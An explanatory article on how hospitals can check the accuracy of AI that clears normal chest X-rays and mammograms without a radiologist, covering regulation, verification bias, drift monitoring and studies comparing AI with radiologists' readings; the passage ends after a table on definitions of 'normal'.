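# Human review, registries and outcomes as ground truth for AI that reads medical images alone

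## What is lost when no radiologist reads the exam?

Autonomous reading is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to issue the final result on a medical image without any person looking at it. Ordinarily a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting images, reads each X-ray or scan and writes a report. Most AI software in radiology assists that doctor by marking suspicious spots or moving urgent scans up the queue, and the doctor still reads the exam. The first radiology products with European certificates for autonomous reading issue final results only for normal exams and pass all others to a radiologist. A cleared exam is one that the AI has classified as normal and that no radiologist reads.

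The argument for letting AI clear exams alone is that it would reduce radiologists' workload. Chest X-rays make up around 40% of diagnostic imaging. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30% and the number of X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report at about 330,000. If software can pick out the plainly normal films, radiologists can spend their time on the rest. But a radiologist's report tells the referring doctor what the film shows and also lets the hospital check the software's result. When the software reads the film alone, the doctor still gets a report, but the hospital has no radiologist's report to compare it with.

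### A chest X-ray pathway

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is the standard example. A radiographer takes the film and the software analyses it. If the software classifies the film as free of abnormalities with high confidence, it issues the final report (Fischer, 2022, *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*). Any other film goes to a radiologist's worklist. Oxipit estimated that this would automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting, depending on the type of institution. Nash and colleagues propose a version for the UK in which a clinician who doubted a normal result could still ask a radiologist to look at the film.

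How much work such a tool saves and how much disease it misses depend on the cut-off for "highly confident". Sensitivity is the share of diseased exams that the AI calls abnormal, and specificity is the share of healthy exams that it calls normal. A more cautious cut-off raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Nash and colleagues cite studies that reached sensitivities above 99% after tuning the cut-off for autonomous use, with specificities between 28% and 67%. At those settings, the software would clear between about a quarter and two-thirds of healthy exams and send the rest of them to a radiologist as false alarms.

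There is also no agreed definition of "normal". One study that Nash and colleagues discuss used the word only for films with no abnormal findings, not even chronic changes or anatomical variants, and put films with only minor findings in a separate class, "unremarkable". The definition affects how a tool is scored as well as how much it saves. For example, clearing a film that shows an old, healed rib fracture is an error under the strict definition but correct under a looser one.

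### Where autonomous reading is legal

In 2022 ChestLink received a CE mark, which medical devices need in the European Union, in risk class IIb. Fischer reported that it could be used in 32 European countries. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* claims that ChestLink was the first imaging AI with regulatory approval to diagnose autonomously. This is true of radiology at most, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which reads retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, in April 2018. The Swedish imaging company Sectra has owned ChestLink since April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit* page.

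Breast screening followed in September 2026, when the Berlin company Vara announced a Class IIb certificate for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms (breast X-rays) with no radiologist reading them. In European programmes, two radiologists read each exam, although around 97% of exams are normal. The certificate covers organised screening and excludes women who come with symptoms. Vara says that any rollout follows national guidelines, and its chief executive, Jonas Muff, wrote the same day that programmes will not adopt the software in clinical practice tomorrow. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* cautions that PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women at 12 German sites that Vara cites as a foundation, tested radiologists working with AI support, not mammograms that nobody read. From 2 August 2028, the EU's AI Act will also require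 human oversight of AI in such devices, and Vara presents its monitoring system as a way to meet that requirement.

UK law bars AI from reporting medical images alone, according to Nash and colleagues in April 2026. The regulations on medical exposure to ionising radiation require a referrer, a practitioner and an operator for every imaging study, and a human operator must sign the report. The report must also be a clinical evaluation that considers the reason for the request. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the chest film is normal, and software that analyses only the film has no access to that reason. Data protection law is another obstacle because patients may opt out of significant decisions that a machine makes alone.

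American hospitals probably have no authorised product that clears radiology exams alone, though this is an inference, not stated outright in any of the announcements cited here. The American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America once urged the FDA to hold off on AI that would replace physicians in interpreting images, including software that identifies normal exams. Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, reported their objection that there was no definable mechanism to ensure an algorithm's performance over time. The two societies were willing to start with autonomous software that detects undiagnosed chronic diseases, such as emphysema, on images taken for other reasons. In November 2026, Sectra (2026) announced demonstrations of autonomous and semi-autonomous chest X-ray software for the Radiological Society of North America's 2026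 meeting, but said only that FDA clearance "is being planned for selected applications". The FDA has given its Breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed a product's path to patients but does not authorise its sale, to software that drafts reports. Aidoc (2026) received one in June for a chest X-ray tool that leaves final approval to a clinician, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced another in November.

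### Ground truth and drift

To score an AI's result, we compare it with a source we take as correct, called the ground truth or reference standard. For a breast lump, this might be a pathologist's examination of the tissue; for a chest film, it might be a radiologist's reading or a later CT scan. The source can still be wrong. For example, radiologists sometimes misread films.

Regulators and hospitals want ground truth before they buy a system, and they still need it afterwards because the AI's accuracy can change over time, which is called drift. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) sorts the causes of drift by what has changed. The patients may differ, as when a model trained on elderly people is used on a younger population. The disease may become more or less common, as in an outbreak. The link between findings and diagnosis may change, as when a new guideline gives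 the same findings a different label. New scanners and imaging protocols alter the images. Muff mentions new hardware, sites with different workflows and the extension of European breast screening to new age groups. A software update can also cause drift, because a model retrained on recent data may lose accuracy on patterns it used to recognise, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting.

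Some of these changes cause a sudden drop in performance. A slide presentation published by the National Academies describes a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain whose performance "rapidly dropped after expansion to other hospitals". The cause was still under investigation. Slow declines are harder to notice, and Guan and colleagues warn that they may go unseen without continuous monitoring. They also describe a form of drift that matters particularly for a tool with a fixed cut-off. In a nine-year study of models that predict kidney injury, the models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities moved away from the true rates. After a similar shift, software that clears every film above a set level of confidence could begin to clear films that it would once have passed to a radiologist.

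The test for drift is simple to write down. Let m be some measure of accuracy, such as sensitivity. A monitor raises the alarm when

m (now) < m (at validation) − δ

where δ is the largest fall that the hospital is willing to tolerate. The left-hand side needs recent exams with known right answers. Without them a hospital can fall back on label-free monitoring, which means watching the AI's inputs and outputs for change without knowing which results were right. If the software used to clear 40% of films and now clears 45%, something has happened, but the percentage alone cannot show whether the additional clearances were correct.

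Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand advise hospitals to monitor AI for drift after introducing it. Their joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), adds that autonomous systems carry higher risks to patients and so need correspondingly more monitoring. But hospitals also have the fewest correct answers to check these systems against. Nash and colleagues point out that when radiologists stop reporting exams, departments can no longer use discrepancy audits (reviews of past reports to find disagreements and errors) for those exams.

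### The row that nobody fills in

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest films, 500 of which show disease, and the AI clears 4,000 of the 10,000.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI calls the film abnormal | 495 | 5,505 | 6,000 |
| AI clears the film | 5 | 3,995 | 4,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is 495 out of 500, or 99%. Specificity is 3,995 out of 9,500, or 42%. In the lower row, 5 of the 4,000 cleared films show disease. This miss rate among cleared exams, called the false omission rate, is 0.125%, or one in 800.

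Now let the hospital run the pathway without checking any cleared films. Radiologists read the 6,000 abnormal ones, and suppose that further tests settle the truth about each. The hospital knows the upper row completely. Of the lower row it knows only the total, 4,000, and the bottom totals for disease present and absent are gone as well, because each of them includes a number from the lower row. Sensitivity is 495 divided by 495 plus the missed cases, and nobody has counted the missed cases. The same records fit all of the following situations:

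| Diseased films among the 4,000 cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity | Miss rate among cleared exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 42% | 0.125% |
| 50 | 91% | 42% | 1.25% |
| 200 | 71% | 41% | 5% |

Specificity barely changes, because a few dozen diseased films make little difference among thousands of healthy ones. Sensitivity falls from excellent to poor, and the hospital cannot tell the first line from the last using its own files.

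A hospital can't tell from its yearly count of confirmed cases alone whether the AI has become worse or disease has become a little rarer. Suppose the count falls from 495 one year to 450 the next. The AI may have found 90% of 500 diseased films and cleared the other 50, or it may have found 99% of about 455 and cleared only 5. The fall is a reason to investigate, and the investigation would have to examine films the AI cleared.

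This is why the miss rate among cleared exams is the quantity to watch. An auditor can estimate it by checking only a sample of cleared exams for missed disease, and can then use it to calculate sensitivity. For example, a miss rate of 0.125% across 4,000 cleared films implies 5 missed cases. If the AI caught 495 others, its sensitivity is 99%. The miss rate also rises sharply when sensitivity falls. If sensitivity drops from 99% to 90%, the number of missed cases rises tenfold and the miss rate rises almost as much.

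It does have to be read alongside the prevalence of the disease, meaning the share of all exams in which disease is present. If p is that share, then

miss rate = (1 − sensitivity) × p ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) × p + specificity × (1 − p)]

If the number of diseased films in the example doubles from 500 to 1,000 and the AI stays the same, the miss rate rises from 0.125% to about 0.26%. The figure is right, because patients with cleared films do face twice the risk, but the software has not become worse. Rare diseases create the opposite problem, because even a useless AI can have a reassuringly low miss rate. In the PRAIM study, radiologists working without AI found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women. A machine that cleared mammograms by coin toss in such a population would have a miss rate of roughly 0.6%, which is the risk the women had before the exam.

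### Why ordinary care does not fill it in

Ordinary care reveals whether some cleared exams were truly normal, but it checks results very unevenly. An abnormal result leads to a radiologist's reading and then perhaps to a CT scan or a biopsy (the removal of tissue for examination), while a cleared exam leads only to a letter with good news. Confirming only some results, usually the positive ones, causes a distortion called verification bias.

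In the example its effect is extreme. An analyst who scored the AI only on films with a confirmed answer would have only the upper row, the films that the AI called abnormal. Sensitivity would be 100% no matter how many diseased films the AI had missed, because none of those are in the row. Specificity would be zero, because every healthy film in the row is a false alarm.

Verifying a few of the cleared exams may not show how often the AI misses disease, because the patients who get further tests are those who stay ill. Suppose 100 of the 4,000 patients with cleared films stay unwell and have a CT scan, and the scans reveal 4 of the 5 missed cases. This works well for finding missed patients, but it gives an estimated miss rate of 4 in 100, which is 32 times the true rate of 5 in 4,000. If doctors later became quicker to order scans, the estimate would fall even if the AI had not changed.

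The FDA described the same difficulty with software that only assists radiologists. In April 2026 it refused a petition to exempt several types of such software from review before sale. The petitioners had argued that radiologists readily detect changes in a device's safety and effectiveness by looking at the images or through routine testing. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency disagreed, because the true state of disease may not be routinely available, or may not be known until the software's output has led to a misdiagnosis. With a screening mammogram, the agency noted, a physician often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. Doctors accept biopsies for suspicious mammograms, but they would not biopsy thousands of women with normal mammograms for an audit.

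Somebody therefore has to check deliberately whether the AI was right about the exams it cleared, and there are three possible sources of evidence. The first is residual human review, in which radiologists keep reading a fraction of the cleared exams, which Nash and colleagues suggest choosing at random. The second is pathology, the laboratory diagnosis of tissue, which cancer registries gather for whole populations and which a hospital can match against the list of people whose exams the AI cleared. The third is later outcomes, such as a cancer diagnosed before the next screening round, a hospital admission or a death. The dispute is over whether radiologists must keep reading some cleared exams for as long as the AI clears them, or whether pathology and later outcomes can reveal a decline in accuracy without that review.

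## Why is human review said to be indispensable?

The case for residual human review has five premises:

1. Hospitals catch reading errors through discrepancy audits, and these audits stop for any exam that radiologists no longer report.
2. Doctors and patients file too few incident reports to replace the audits.
3. Pathology results and later outcomes arrive too late to show a decline while it is under way.
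4. No software can reliably detect the decline instead.
5. Only a radiologist looking at the image can judge every kind of finding on it now.

If all five hold, radiologists must read a sample of cleared exams for as long as the AI clears them.

### Who holds the premises

Nash and colleagues give the first two reasons. They expect adverse event reports to be insufficient because people report so few problems with medical devices of any kind. They suggest the random rereading mentioned earlier, and trainees could do some of it, since they need practice at recognising a normal film. They offer it as one example of a check that hospitals could plan and do not call it indispensable.

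Audits that use radiologists' reports to find an AI's misses stop working when those reports are no longer written. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) describes an audit of AI that looks for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). In the simple version, staff check whether the AI was right about the films it flagged. In the fuller version, they search the radiologists' reports for pneumothorax and count a miss wherever a report mentions one that the AI did not flag. A rise in disagreement between AI and radiologists from 3% to 8% over two audit cycles could prompt a review. Once the AI clears films without a radiologist, the simple audit still works but never examines a cleared film. The fuller audit finds no misses among the cleared films because they have no reports to search.

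Incident reports depend on someone noticing the error, and at present that is often a radiologist. *Effective Strategies for Post Production Monitoring of AI Algorithms in Radiology*, from the imaging informatics society SIIM, calls radiologists the "canaries in the coal mine". In Europe the manufacturer carries the main legal responsibility for surveillance, but HealthManagement's *Post Market Surveillance for AI in Medical Imaging* describes radiologists and their departments as active in monitoring performance and reporting incidents. When AI clears an exam on its own, the first person to suspect a mistake will probably be a doctor whose patient comes back still ill. That doctor may not know what to report or to whom. A radiologist interviewed for Chow, Lee and Wu's *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025) said that the field still had to define an "AI adverse event"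 before anyone could set up a system for reporting one.

The premise about delay has wide support. In the joint statement on AI tools mentioned in the previous section, five radiology societies acknowledged that ground truth that is both accurate and contemporaneous is hard to obtain. According to Chow and colleagues' summary, the societies prefer continuous real-time monitoring to periodic checks and set yearly re-evaluation as the minimum. A cancer that the AI misses at screening may not be found until the next round, which can be years away.

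The Royal College's guidance gives less support to human review. It tells departments to audit AI against a reference standard, ideally pathology or the patient's final outcome, and accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging as an alternative. A radiologist's reading is therefore second best. On this view, the advantages of human review are speed and the wider range of findings it covers. A single chest film can show a collapsed lung, a misplaced feeding tube and a small tumour, but a cancer registry would record only the tumour. Nash and colleagues' proposal relies on this wider coverage, although they do not say so.

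### The debate at RSNA 2025

Warren Gefter, an emeritus professor of radiology at the University of Pennsylvania, argues most bluntly for the premise about software. In December 2025, he debated his colleague Saurabh Jha at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) on whether AI is ready to read chest X-rays alone. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Gefter thinks autonomous AI would need highly reliable, continuous, real-time methods of detecting drift, "which, frankly, do not exist currently".

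Jha replied that the chest film is no longer a means of diagnosis. He compared it to a pulse oximeter reading or a white blood cell count, a data point that doctors combine with others. A pathologist does not recount the cells to confirm the machine's figure, and Jha saw no more reason for a radiologist to confirm each film. For films taken with a portable machine, he wanted a summary of only where the tubes and lines are, whether the lungs are better or worse aerated, and whether there is a pneumothorax. RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* reports his claim that interpreting these films no longer requires a medical degree.

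The comparison with blood counts is a good one, but it supports more checking than it first appears to. Laboratories trust automated counts partly because staff regularly run control samples with known values through the machine. The nearest equivalent in radiology is to test the AI on a fixed set of exams with settled answers. Kottler (2024) calls this stress testing in *Technological Innovation & Considerations for Post Market Performance Monitoring in Radiology*, a presentation about monitoring AI that drafts reports. Stress testing can reveal a faulty software update and can include rare findings. But Kottler notes that it is intermittent, covers only the problems testers expect, and doesn't detect changes in the data unless someone refreshes the answers. Control blood also goes through the same machine as patients' blood, whereas stored X-rays don't go through the hospital's new scanner,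 so the AI could do well on the test set and badly on the scanner's images.

Jha and Gefter may also disagree less about cleared exams than the debate suggests. Jha wanted radiologists in the loop, though not for every film, and said their role "would be quality control". Gefter accepted that AI does well on narrow tasks, such as identifying normal films, but objected to totally autonomous interpretation.

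Much of the other evidence was about software that writes whole reports. Eun Kyoung Hong, the Stanford radiologist who adjudicated the debate, estimated that 15% to 20% of generated reports contain hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the software's input. When she compared four such models, the share of reports with hallucinations ranged from 5% to 55%. Software that only decides whether a film is normal enough to clear has fewer opportunities to make that kind of error, although its accuracy can still drift. In an informal RSNA poll, 68.4% agreed with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha. The question was about interpreting chest films in general, so the result is weak evidence about how to monitor software that only clears normal ones.

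Gefter's statement about drift detection does bear on cleared exams, and there is published evidence against which to check it.

### Labels from radiologists' reports

One way to automate an audit is to have software read the radiologists' reports. The hospital stores the AI's result for a scan, and a radiologist reads the same scan and writes a report. A large language model then labels the report "yes" or "no" for whether it describes the disease in question. A program compares this label with the AI's result and counts the agreements, false alarms and misses. *A Multisite, Report-Based, Centralized Infrastructure for Feedback and Monitoring of Radiology AI/ML* (2020) proposed this kind of monitoring before today's language models existed, using labels collected while radiologists dictated their reports.

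Intracranial haemorrhage, bleeding inside the skull, has become the usual test case. Carey's *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring* describes a study of 332,809 head CT scans from 37 American practices. A detector made by Aidoc had flagged 13,569 of them for haemorrhage. Radiologists reviewed 200 cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo had classified 199 of the reports correctly, 120 as describing a haemorrhage and 79 as describing none, and its one mistake was on a report of an ageing collection of fluid. The detector and the radiologist's report agreed in only 60% of the 200 cases. Most of the disagreements were false alarms by the detector, but in 3.5% of cases it had found a real haemorrhage that the reporting radiologist missed. An audit that treated the report as the truth would have counted those as errors by the detector.

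The study could not show how many haemorrhages Aidoc missed, because its 200 cases came from scans that Aidoc had flagged, as Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) note in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework*. Radiology Partners, whose research institute took part in the study, holds a minority interest in Aidoc, according to Kottler's disclosures.

Flanders and colleagues ran a larger test of the labelling. They used 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals. A detector made by Viz.ai had flagged 1,469 of these, or 4.9%. Nine language models read the concluding section of each radiologist's report. Two radiologists then checked 1,726 of these conclusions by hand, including every case in which the majority of the language models differed from the detector. They judged 236, or 14%, too ambiguous or incomplete to tell whether there was a haemorrhage, as when a report says only "no change".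 On the rest, the best language model correctly identified 85% of the reports that described a haemorrhage and 72% of those that did not. These figures understate its accuracy on ordinary reports, because most of the sample was disputed cases.

The choice of language model also affected the detector's apparent accuracy. Flanders and colleagues scored the detector by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The score was 0.52 when GPT-4o alone supplied the labels and 0.57 when all nine models voted, although the detector's results were the same. A hospital that switched language models halfway through the year could therefore mistake a change in the labels for a change in the detector's performance.

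Flanders and colleagues also warn that the radiologists could see the detector's result while they dictated. If a radiologist accepts a wrong result from the AI, the report contains the same error and the audit counts the case as agreement.

In a third study, Chavoshi, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 52,719 head CT reports from one year to see whether a detector did worse for particular patients or types of bleed. Three trainee radiologists labelled 500 exams by hand. The researchers used 400 of the reports to refine GPT-4o's instructions and tested it on the other 100, which senior radiologists had also labelled.

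All of this is useful where radiologists report every scan, as they did in the three studies. When the AI clears an exam alone, the only report on file is the AI's own. A language model that reads it will label the exam normal, and the program will record an agreement. If a hospital didn't exclude these exams, its AI's measured accuracy would rise as soon as radiologists stopped reading them. The language model saves the labour of reading reports, but checking the AI still requires a radiologist to read the scan.

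### Changes in the AI's outputs

*New Epochs in AI Supervision* (Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods of label-free monitoring, neither of which needs a report. Suppose the AI scores every chest film for how likely it is to show consolidation, which is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material. At the end of the month, the hospital works out what share of films received each score. Temporal stability compares this distribution with the same AI's distributions from earlier months. Predictive divergence compares it with other AI models' distributions for the same films.

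Both comparisons need a number for how far apart two distributions are. If P(x) is the share of films with score x in one distribution and Q(x) the share in the other, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log [P(x) ÷ Q(x)]

with the sum taken over all scores. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate, but it gives a different answer if P and Q change places. Venugopal and colleagues therefore used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, M:

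JS(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms. For example, if the AI used to clear 40% of films and now clears 45%, the divergence between the two sets of results is about 0.002.

Venugopal and colleagues tried this on 3,993 chest films from one imaging clinic, using three commercial products that detect consolidation. The last batch came from June 2020, at the start of the first wave of COVID-19.

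| Jensen–Shannon divergence | May 2020 | June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI1 against AI2 | 0.112 | 0.272 |
| AI1 against AI3 | 0.515 | 0.173 |
| AI2 against AI3 | 0.568 | 0.228 |
| AI1 against its own previous month | 0.105 | 0.435 |
| AI2 against its own previous month | 0.070 | 0.505 |
| AI3 against its own previous month | 0.183 | 0.465 |

Every product's outputs moved far beyond the 20% tolerance that the researchers had set. But the researchers had no ground truth for these films, so they could not say whether any product had become less accurate. COVID-19 often causes consolidation, so an accurate AI should flag more films when more patients have the disease. A large enough increase would have set off the alarm even if the AI were perfect. For example, if the share of films with consolidation rises from 5% to 50% and the AI labels every film correctly, the divergence is about 0.21. The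 AI would be as accurate as before, but a hospital would have to check the films to find that out.

The comparison between products was misleading in the other direction. AI3 moved much closer to the other two in June, which under this method should mean it had improved. Venugopal and colleagues suspect that AI3 had been reporting consolidation too often all along and that the epidemic had made its answers look right.

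Harmful errors can also leave the overall mix of outputs unchanged. In the hypothetical hospital from the previous section, the AI clears 4,000 of 10,000 films and misses 5 of 500 diseased ones. If it began to clear 50 more diseased films and 50 fewer healthy ones, it would still clear 4,000, so the divergence between its old and new results would be zero, but its sensitivity would fall from 99% to 89%. In screening, errors could go unnoticed even if they didn't cancel out. With about 6 cancers per 1,000 women, an AI that stopped flagging cancers altogether would clear at most 0.6 percentage points more mammograms, which could easily be lost in ordinary monthly variation.

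Label-free monitoring does better with sudden technical faults. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a scanner whose software was updated in week 6. The AI's divergence from its baseline crossed the threshold in week 7. Staff paused the AI and corrected how the system prepared images for it, and the divergence returned to normal by week 10. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a similar case in breast screening, where the share of exams an AI flagged for recall tripled to nearly 50% after a routine upgrade to the mammography software. The clinical team noticed, and a new cut-off solved the problem. Staff would have had less reason to investigate a fault that made the AI clear too many exams, because it would have reduced their work.

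### A second opinion from other models

Comparing whole distributions shows that something has changed, but not which exams are wrong. Several models can instead analyse each scan, with disagreement among them treated as a warning about that scan. Fang, Johnston and colleagues built such a system at Stanford, described in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025). They trained five models to detect intracranial haemorrhage and ran them alongside an FDA-authorised commercial detector on 2,919 head CTs with known answers.

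| | Detector called haemorrhage | Detector called no haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right, all five models agree | 632 | 847 |
| Detector right, at least one model differs | 151 | 697 |
| Detector wrong, at least one model differs | 39 | 415 |
| Detector wrong, all five models agree | 21 | 117 |

The wrong calls in the right-hand column are the 532 haemorrhages that the detector missed. In 415 of these, at least one of the other models gave a different answer, which could have sent the scan to a radiologist. In the other 117, all five models made the same mistake, so there was no warning. Fang and colleagues found that when every model was wrong, the haemorrhage was usually extremely subtle or the scan contained something that closely resembled one. The method therefore gives the least protection to patients whose bleeds are hard to see.

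Fang and colleagues designed the method to assist radiologists, but the figures also show what it could do for an autonomous pathway. The detector called 2,076 scans negative, and 532 of those (25.6%) showed a haemorrhage. If radiologists reread only the 1,112 negative scans on which the models disagreed, they would find 415 of the missed haemorrhages, compared with about 285 if they reread the same number of negative scans chosen at random. The 964 negative scans on which the models agreed would include the other 117 (12.1%).

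This result came from a collection where 45% of scans showed a haemorrhage, and the benefit shrinks as disease becomes rarer. Fang and colleagues recalculated their results for different prevalences, this time issuing a warning about a negative scan only when all five models disagreed with the detector. At a prevalence of 30%, the warnings allowed a relative gain in accuracy of 3.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. At 5%, which is still higher than the prevalence in screening, the gain was 0.41% and the false-alarm rate was 1.4%.

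Kottler says this approach needs no report but warns that it may not detect drift unless someone retrains the models. The models all receive images from the same scanner, so a change in the scanner could make them all worse at once. Flanders and colleagues call the cost of running several commercial image-reading models prohibitive.

On this evidence, Gefter is right that software cannot yet detect drift reliably without fresh ground truth. It can detect an abrupt fault and help choose which cleared exams a radiologist should reread. Hospitals would still need to check some exams on which all the models agree, because those exams contain the mistakes the models share. The evidence does not show that a radiologist must do the checking, since a later scan or a tissue diagnosis could also settle whether the AI was right.

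### What departments do now

Few departments seem to monitor their AI closely, even while radiologists still read everything. Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists, 10 in Europe and 6 in the United States, between April and June 2024. Ten were not monitoring AI, mostly because their projects were still in an early validation phase. Those who described a method usually compared the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand, often only while evaluating a product before full use. One used language processing to extract diagnoses from reports. Others doubted this was accurate enough, and one pointed out that a department would then have two uncertain systems to check. Four thought methods without ground truth could be a useful supplement.

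The sample was small and made up of people interested in AI. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of them. But other sources report similar findings. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents were not comparing the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI of all kinds, reports that 58.1% of a national sample of American hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and that most of those that did had no way to detect drift continuously. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes most monitoring in radiology as a laborious review of small, hand-labelled samples.

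Some departments give radiologists a button to record whether they agree with the AI. One interviewee objected that some radiologists click and some do not, and that "you often click the errors rather than the normals". Error rates calculated from such clicks would be too high by an unknown amount.

The most common complaint was a lack of time and resources. One radiologist had done the monitoring unpaid and without any recognition of the hours. This is a practical problem for residual human review, which would require departments to read additional films when they already lack the time to compare the AI with reports they have written. They would also have bought the software to reduce the number of films they read.

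## How good a reference is a radiologist's reading?

Residual human review treats the radiologist's reading as correct and scores the AI against it. Researchers can check how well this assumption holds by scoring both the radiologist and the AI against a stronger reference, such as a panel of specialists or several years of follow-up. In a Danish study of chest X-rays and a British study of mammograms, the AI found more of the disease than the radiologists did but also raised more false alarms.

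### Chest films against a panel

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compared an AI with routine radiology reports on the chest X-rays of 1,529 adults at four Danish hospitals. The AI was ChestLink (Diagnostic Imaging, *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*). Two chest radiologists formed the reference panel, and a third settled their disagreements. None of them saw the AI's results (RSNA, *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays*, 2023). The panel called 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal, including 617 it called critically abnormal.

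| | ChestLink | Routine reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal films called abnormal | 1,090 of 1,100 (99.1%) | 779 of 1,078 (72.3%) |
| Critical films called abnormal | 616 of 617 (99.8%) | 558 of 597 (93.5%) |
| Normal films called normal | 120 of 429 (28.0%) | 91.8% |

The totals for the reports are smaller because the researchers left out reports too vague to classify.

The bottom row explains much of the other two. ChestLink called 72% of the normal films abnormal, and a radiologist who did the same would also miss very little. Plesner and colleagues made this point and thought that comparing the two accuracies was not meaningful. They also thought that the reports' sensitivity of 72.3% was probably too low, because 190 of the 299 films that the reports missed had only "unremarkable" findings, which these hospitals do not routinely report.

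A follow-up study by the same group excluded such findings. According to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), the routine reports missed 158 of 1,231 films with something worth reporting, a sensitivity of 87.2%. That miss rate, about one in eight, is a fairer estimate of what a routine reading overlooks. The researchers then set the AI's cut-off so that it also missed 158 films, and a chest radiologist graded the misses without knowing whether they came from the AI or the routine reports. The AI's misses were more serious on average. Plesner attributed this to radiologists interpreting a finding in light of the patient's condition, which the AI does not do.

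The group has also found that radiologists do better than AI at some tasks. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray* describes a test of commercial tools for detecting particular diseases. According to RSNA (2023), Plesner concluded that AI is good at identifying normal films but should not make diagnoses alone.

In the 2023 study, ChestLink cleared 130 films, 10 of which were abnormal, so the miss rate among cleared exams was 7.7%. The study's summary omits this rate, which is more useful to an auditor than the figures it gives. The rate is high for software with 99.1% sensitivity because 72% of the films in these hospitals were abnormal. Only one of the ten abnormal films (0.8% of those cleared) was critical. It was from a 44-year-old man with a faint pneumonia, which a CT scan showed five hours later. The other nine had findings such as an extra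 rib in the neck or slight wear of the spine.

In their routine reports, the hospitals' radiologists had also called the critical film normal, along with the four lesser misses that the researchers chose to illustrate. An auditor who read the films as these radiologists did would therefore have overlooked at least five of the AI's ten errors.

### Mammograms against three years of follow-up

Panels judge what they can see on the film, but an AI can also be scored against cancers diagnosed later. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, testing Google's mammography AI on 115,973 women from five screening services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). They counted a woman as having cancer if it was diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram, the UK's three-year screening interval plus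 a three-month margin. They counted her as healthy only if she later had a clear screen, unless she was about to pass the age limit for screening. Local records of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screens) were incomplete, so the researchers added known cases at random until each service matched its nationally recorded rate.

This gave a total of 2,001 cancers. Screening had found 876 of them at the time, 336 appeared between screens, and the next screen found 789. The AI's sensitivity was 0.541, compared with 0.437 for the first of the two human readers. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 0.943 compared with 0.952.

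This ground truth counts more than half of the cancers as missed by the first reader, but some of those tumours surfaced two or three years later and were presumably invisible, or not there, on the earlier mammogram. It may also overstate the AI's accuracy. The AI flagged 25.0% of the women who went on to have an interval cancer, but it marked the exact lesion in only 58.1% of those it flagged, so some of its counted successes were for the wrong spot. The human readers could not be checked in the same way because they had not marked lesions digitally.

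Kelly and colleagues also scored the AI against only the cancers that screening had found at the time. Its sensitivity rose from 0.541 to 0.913 because this standard left out every cancer that the human readers had missed. If the AI flagged one of those missed cancers, it counted as a false alarm. A hospital that relied only on its radiologists' readings to identify cancers would be using this kind of standard.

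### Disagreement about what is normal

Nash and colleagues pointed out that "normal" has no agreed definition, which greatly affects any audit. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial AI on 1,670 films from two Dutch hospitals, while three chest radiologists sorted the same films by how much the findings mattered. At a cautious cut-off, the AI cleared 314 films.

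| What counts as a miss | Films | Miss rate among cleared exams |
|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 60 | 19.1% |
| Findings that are at least clinically relevant | 15 | 4.8% |
| Urgent findings only | 4 | 1.3% |

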